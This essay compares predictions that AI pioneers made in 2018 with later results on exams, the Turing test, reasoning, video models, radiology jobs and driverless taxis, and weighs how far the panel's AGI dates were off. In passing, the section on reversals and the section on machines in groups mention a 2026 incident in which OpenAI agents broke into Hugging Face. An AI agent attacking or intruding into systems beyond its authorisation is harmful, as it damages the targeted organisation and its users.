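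Public pressure is harder to measure. After ChatGPT, journalists wanted expert opinions on AI, and a pioneer who regretted his work made a better story. That may have encouraged Hinton and Bengio to speak often and in strong terms. But Bengio said that changing his mind was painful and made him question the value of his career, so he is unlikely to have been just following fashion.

The two men also influenced each other. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking, but his blog post credits Hinton's talk for the argument about digital hardware. They may have concluded separately that AI was closer than they had thought, but their agreement about what would follow was less independent.

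### How famous reversals can mislead

Hinton and Bengio both became much more worried, but they are the only clear reversals on existential risk among the 15 people in the table. Because they are two of the three "godfathers" of AI, along with LeCun, their change might give the impression that most of the experts of 2018 reversed their position. The 15 also aren't a random sample of the 45 people Ford and Brockman published, since famous people and people who comment on AI for a living are much easier to follow.

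Newspapers make the problem worse because they rarely report that a professor's views haven't changed since 2019. Some contributors have also had no chance to reconsider. Dennett died in April 2024, so nobody can know what he would have thought of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The reversals do not prove that the new forecasts are right. Hinton and Bengio were among the best-informed people on AI in 2018, yet the progress of the next five years surprised them. That is good evidence that experts could not forecast AI well, and it is a reason to doubt their present dates too. Bengio told Ford that nobody had a clue, which may have been sounder than the range of decades to centuries he later remembered believing.

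## The predictions against what happened

None of the dates for AGI in Ford's poll has passed, but some of the contributors' other claims can already be checked. Few claims in the two books include both an observable outcome and a date, so some of the verdicts below depend on what the speaker most likely meant. "Open" means that the time has not run out or that the evidence conflicts. These claims are a selection, so a count of hits and misses would not measure anyone's general accuracy.

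| Contributor | Claim in 2018 | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Machines cannot yet read a chemistry textbook and then solve written exam problems | Chemistry exams; learning from a single book | High marks, after training on far more than one book | Exams met; learning from one book open |
| Russell | The missing breakthroughs have "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines" | What produced later progress | Mostly more data and computing, in language | Failed for language; open for planning |
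| Bengio | Text alone gives a computer little grasp of meaning | Models trained only on text | Sensible answers about physical things | Failed |
| Hinton | A two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years, very probably not by the end of 2029 | Conversation experiments | Success at five minutes | Open |
| Hinton | Reasoning will arrive late | Mathematics contests | Gold-medal standard in 2025 | Order met; delay too vague |
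| Hinton | Communities of AI systems, not single general-purpose ones | Design of leading systems | General-purpose models that can also work in teams | Teams met; the rest failed |
| LeCun | About ten years to learn how the world works from video | Models trained on video | Simple robot tasks, with gaps in basic physics | Open until about 2028 |
| LeCun | Radiologists will keep their jobs | Employment and training posts | Both grew | Met so far |
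| Pearl | When deep learning fails, nobody knows why | Attempts to trace a model's workings | Partial explanations | Largely still true |
| Kurzweil | AGI by 2029, shown by a Turing test | His bet with Mitch Kapor | The bet runs to the end of 2029 | Open |
| Brooks | Something will replace deep learning as the leading idea | What became the leading idea | Large language models | Met by his own account, but doubtful |

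### Textbooks, text and scale

Russell wanted a machine to solve real chemistry problems and show its derivations. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 5 on the American Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which includes written problems, up from 2 for GPT-3.5. Russell expected biology and physics to follow, and GPT-4 also scored 5 in biology and 4 in one of the physics exams. In a 2025 study using ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models on average outscored the best human chemists who took part. The models also failed some basic tasks and were too confident in their wrong answers. Most ChemBench questions were multiple choice, which Russell had ruled out.

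Exams do not test whether these models can learn from a textbook, because their training text probably already includes many chemistry books and worked solutions. A 2024 experiment with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, came closer to Russell's idea. Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But researchers at the University of Amsterdam examined this kind of test and found that almost all the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. Russell wanted the machine to get the right answers for the right reasons, and whether models can do that is still unresolved.

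His claim about datasets and machines was less accurate. GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. It could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly.

Russell could reply that a conceptual breakthrough was needed and had already happened. Both models were transformers, neural networks in which each word in a passage can draw information directly from the others. The key paper on transformers appeared in June 2017, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. That same month, Marcus told IEEE Spectrum that current techniques weren't strong enough for the hard problems in language and common sense. In his interview with Ford, published by Packt Publishing, Bengio said that "attention" mechanisms, the main component of transformers, had been central to the success of machine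 translation. Nobody in the book forecast what would happen when engineers built much larger networks around these mechanisms.

Later progress in reasoning came partly from a change of method, as companies from 2024 used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer could check. Russell also said AI lacked the ability to invent its own large units of planning. Agents built on language models now plan and carry out long jobs on computers, but they mostly use kinds of plans that people have already written down, so this part of his claim is still open.

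Bengio had doubted that a computer could learn what words mean from text alone. In 2023 Microsoft researchers asked an early, text-only version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. One good answer might be luck, but Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick at Brown University had already run a more systematic test. They gave GPT-3 a few examples that linked words for colours to numbers, or words for directions to positions on a grid, and it could often work out what related words referred to.

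Bengio's claim therefore failed as a forecast of what computers could learn from text, and he later said that the progress had surprised him. A philosopher could still argue that a system which answers correctly does not "actually get the meaning", and no exam can settle that. Newer models are a poor test of Bengio's claim because many of them also train on images and sound.

### Reasoning and machines in groups

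Hinton expected large networks to take "quite a long time" to reason as well as people, and to overtake people at many other things first. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, earning gold-medal scores. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

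Hinton had the order right, because speech recognition, translation and fluent writing all came earlier. He may have expected it to take more than seven years, but he gave no figure. Contest problems test only one kind of reasoning. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles had enough pieces. Critics replied that some of the puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write.

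As an example of uneven progress, Hinton expected neural networks to master medical images before they could reason well about them. General-purpose models progressed in the opposite order. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that a system built on an OpenAI model had correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of 304 difficult written cases. Doctors diagnosed 20 percent correctly, though they worked without colleagues or reference books. That September, in a test on 50 difficult medical images, GPT-5 got 30 percent right and specialist radiologists got 83 percent.

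Russell had also told Ford that early AGI systems would be "very spiky", with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. This describes the models of 2025 well. His example was less accurate. He thought machines might master military and corporate strategy before they could understand complex text, but they learned to understand text first.

Hinton thought advanced AI would need communities of many systems that learned from different data and shared the results, and he did not expect single, general-purpose machines. Companies now spread training over thousands of chips that process different data and constantly share their adjustments, but the product is one model. ChatGPT is a single general-purpose system, although Hinton had in mind the robot from *Star Trek*.

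Groups of models became useful later, mainly for doing work rather than for learning. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which one model divides a question among several others that search at the same time. On the company's own test, the group did 90 percent better than a single model but processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were also a group.

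### The two-hour conversation and Kurzweil's bet

Ford asked Hinton about a two-hour Turing test, the same length as the one in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules of the bet, which was made through the Long Now Foundation. Three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people. Kapor bet against the computer because he thought human intelligence depends on having a body and living among other people.

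The best-known recent experiment was much shorter. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published it in March 2025. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

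GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, its score fell to 36 percent. The test therefore measured how well the model could pose as a person as well as its intelligence. Kurzweil had told Ford that a program could pass a short test with simple tricks, which is why he wanted a test lasting hours. A program that can imitate a stranger for five minutes may still contradict itself or forget something over two hours. The experiment is good evidence that the short test no longer separates people from machines, but it doesn't settle Hinton's forecast.

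Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the outcome of the bet. In October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a similar question, about when a machine would pass a long test in which well-informed judges tried hard to expose it, the median answer was May 2029, which implies a probability only a little above 50 percent by the end of that year. The two forecasts may differ because the rules were different or because different people answered. By either forecast, Hinton's "very small" probability for the 2020s now looks much too low.

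Winning the bet wouldn't prove that Kurzweil was right about AGI, because others doubt that passing the Turing test requires full human intelligence. Kurzweil himself accepts that failing the test proves little, because whales and octopuses behave intelligently and would also fail. LeCun thought that the test had "already been and gone" to some extent by 2018. Ng (2026) argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the traditional test cannot reliably detect AGI, and proposes a different one.

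Kurzweil also told Ford that expert opinion was moving towards his own. By his account, experts in 1999 had expected AGI to take hundreds of years, those at Dartmouth in 2006 had expected about 50 years, and by 2018 the consensus was 20 to 30 years. He remembered the Dartmouth meeting too favourably, since many of the people polled there had answered "never".

### Video and radiologists

LeCun told Ford it would probably take ten years to find a way for machines to learn how the world works by watching video, and for this to have practical results. In June 2025, when LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, the company released V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts of it. After training on another 62 hours of video of robots at work, the model could control a robot arm in a laboratory that wasn't in its training video. It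 succeeded in picking up and moving unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time.

Meta also published tests of basic physical understanding, such as judging whether an event in a video is possible. People scored 85 to 95 percent, and the best models scored well below that. LeCun, whose ten-year forecast runs to 2028, has since founded a company to work on the problem, so he evidently doesn't think anyone has solved it.

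He told Ford that there would be no significant progress until machines could learn by prediction, without labels. He was right about the method, but he expected it to work on video rather than text. Language models learn this way, and they made rapid progress on text while video remained difficult. Hinton's example of predicting the next word was closer to what happened.

LeCun also said that radiologists would keep their jobs even if AI became better than them at finding tumours. Hinton had made the opposite forecast in 2016, saying that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would overtake them within five or perhaps ten years. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400, and was using more than 250 AI models. American hospitals offered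 a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

LeCun's forecast has been correct so far. He also thought radiologists would spend more time talking to patients and less time looking at screens. The staffing figures are not evidence of that, because hospitals may just have ordered more scans.

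### Pearl's opaque machines

Pearl complained in Possible Minds that people had no idea what to fix when deep learning failed. Researchers have made some progress on this. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how one of its language models reaches an answer. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model first represent Texas and then use it to reach Austin. When they changed the internal representation from Texas to California, its answer changed to Sacramento. This is the kind of intervention Pearl recommends, and it is much better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own explanation would be.

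But Anthropic said that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then captured only part of what happened. Pearl's claim was too strong if he meant that nobody would ever have any idea why a system failed, but it still describes most failures.

Language models have also complicated Pearl's argument that a system can't learn about causes from records alone. A model trained on text about weather can explain why pushing a barometer needle does not cause a storm, because people have already written the explanation down. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that text contains causal knowledge from the people who wrote it. His barometer argument still applies to a system given only barometer readings and weather records.

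### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is easier to score than anyone else in either book. On 1 January 2018, before his interview with Ford, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven more predictions before their dates and counted 19 still open. He concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

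Most of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such predictions are correct even if the event never happens, so a pessimist who makes them will usually score well. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5 percent in 2025, so he was right, but he says even 2027 was "probably itself wildly optimistic." He did worse when he also gave a latest date. He predicted that some city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks this prediction is in grave danger of failing.

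Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the hardest of his to judge. He wrote that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted part of one city, would not exist before 2032. By August 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 1,800 cars in five American cities, and many of its customers would say they already had such a service. Brooks disagrees because the cars still depend on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos sent requests for human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions.

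He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. His facts are good, but a passenger in a car with nobody at the wheel would probably still call it driverless. He is stricter with himself on his prediction that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services with remote staff, which makes that prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expects to be right, because Waymo planned to reach only ten cities in 2026.

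These results also help settle the disagreement about driverless cars among Ford's interviewees. Those who expected a general service within about five years were wrong, and Russell was right to say the world would be lucky to have one by then. But Brooks's estimate of "decades" now looks too long for the centres of some large cities.

Brooks gives himself credit for predicting that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. On whether he saw language models coming, he answers "No and yes", meaning that he was right about the timing but had no idea what the new thing would be. But when Ford asked what he meant by deep learning, Brooks agreed that it was neural networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation. Large language models fit that description, so by his own definition the next big thing was more deep learning.

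His predictions about robots have held up better. He predicted that no robot could carry a parcel from a van into a house before 2028, and in 2026 he had not seen even a convincing laboratory demonstration of this, or a home robot that could cope with clutter and a single step. But he was too hopeful about care for the elderly. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. He now says he overestimated how much research governments and companies would fund. He is judging his own predictions, and he runs a robotics company, but he keeps the original wording public so that anyone can check his verdicts.

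The list doesn't include his date of 2200 for AGI. The closest entry is a robot that understands its own existence and that of humans the way a six-year-old does, which he doesn't expect before 2050.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

If current systems already count as AGI, all 18 dates in Ford's poll were too late, including Kurzweil's. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the leading AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was "already here". They compared the models of the time to the first electronic computers, which were general-purpose machines despite their many faults. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature*, arguing that it is unfair to require a machine to be good at everything when no person is.

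*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by a large group of researchers including Bengio, Marcus, Tegmark and Tallinn, reached a different answer. It defined AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the weakness Brooks had described to Ford in 2018. Newer models may do better, and another group could reasonably weight the ten abilities differently.

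Ford's loose definition of AGI can't settle whether it has arrived, because his interviewees already disagreed about what would count. Ng calls AGI a term of hype. So some companies and researchers can say AGI has arrived and others can deny it, even when they agree about what every system can do.

### If AGI came in 2032

If everyone in the poll accepted a machine built in 2032 as AGI, Kurzweil's date would be three years too early and the other 17 would be between four and 168 years too late. The 18 dates would be off by about 68 years on average.

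Someone whose 50 percent date is 2068 gives half of the probability to an earlier arrival, so AGI in 2032 would look worse for their forecast than it is. How much it should surprise them depends on how they spread that half over the years, which Ford didn't ask about. If they thought the chance was the same every year until AGI arrived, a date of 2068 would imply an 18 percent chance by 2032. A date of 2118 would imply 9 percent, and Brooks's 2200 about 5 percent. The average over all 18 people is also about 18 percent.

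That assumption favors the panel. Someone who believed, as LeCun did, that researchers had to solve several hard problems one after another would have given AGI almost no chance in the first few years. They would have been much more wrong about 2032 than someone with the same 50 percent date but a wider spread of possible dates.

The 17 late dates would not be 17 separate failures, because all 18 people were forecasting the same event and one surprise would make nearly all of them late together. If they had each forecast a different, unrelated invention, about half of their 50 percent dates should have turned out too late. Seventeen or more would be too late only about once in 14,000 attempts, so that result would be overwhelming evidence of bad judgement.

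Averaging the forecasts of 18 experts can cancel out their mistakes only if they make different ones. Ford's interviewees knew the same research, and almost none of them foresaw how much a machine could learn by predicting text. If this made most of their dates too late, averaging would not have corrected the error, and neither would asking another 18 people with the same training. A government that planned around the mean date of 2099 would have thought it had decades to prepare. The four dates of 2040 or earlier would have been more useful to it.

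### Too slow, or right to be cautious

The argument that the panel's forecasts were far too slow rests on later progress on the obstacles its members named. Within about seven years, machines learned to answer questions from text, hold a convincing short conversation and write mathematical proofs. The people who were wrong about language mostly expected too little, and several of them have since moved their own dates earlier. Recent expert surveys also give much earlier dates than Ford's panel did.

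Sceptics can point out that intelligence involves more than passing exams. Progress on robot hands, housework and learning from video has been slow, and driverless cars still need human help years after many people expected them to be everywhere. Language may have been only the first of the hills Bengio and LeCun described, and lasting memory and physical skill may be much higher ones. If so, a date of 2068 could still be about right.

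Which reading is stronger depends partly on what AGI has to do. Ford asked about general reasoning, and by that standard the evidence since 2018 suggests that most of his panel gave dates that were too late. If AGI also has to assemble furniture and look after a frail person, Brooks's caution has held up much better.

The poll will provide few further tests, because only four of its dates fall before 2068. All four will have passed by 2041. If AGI has not arrived by then, that alone would not refute them, for the same reason that its arrival in 2032 would not refute the 14 later dates.
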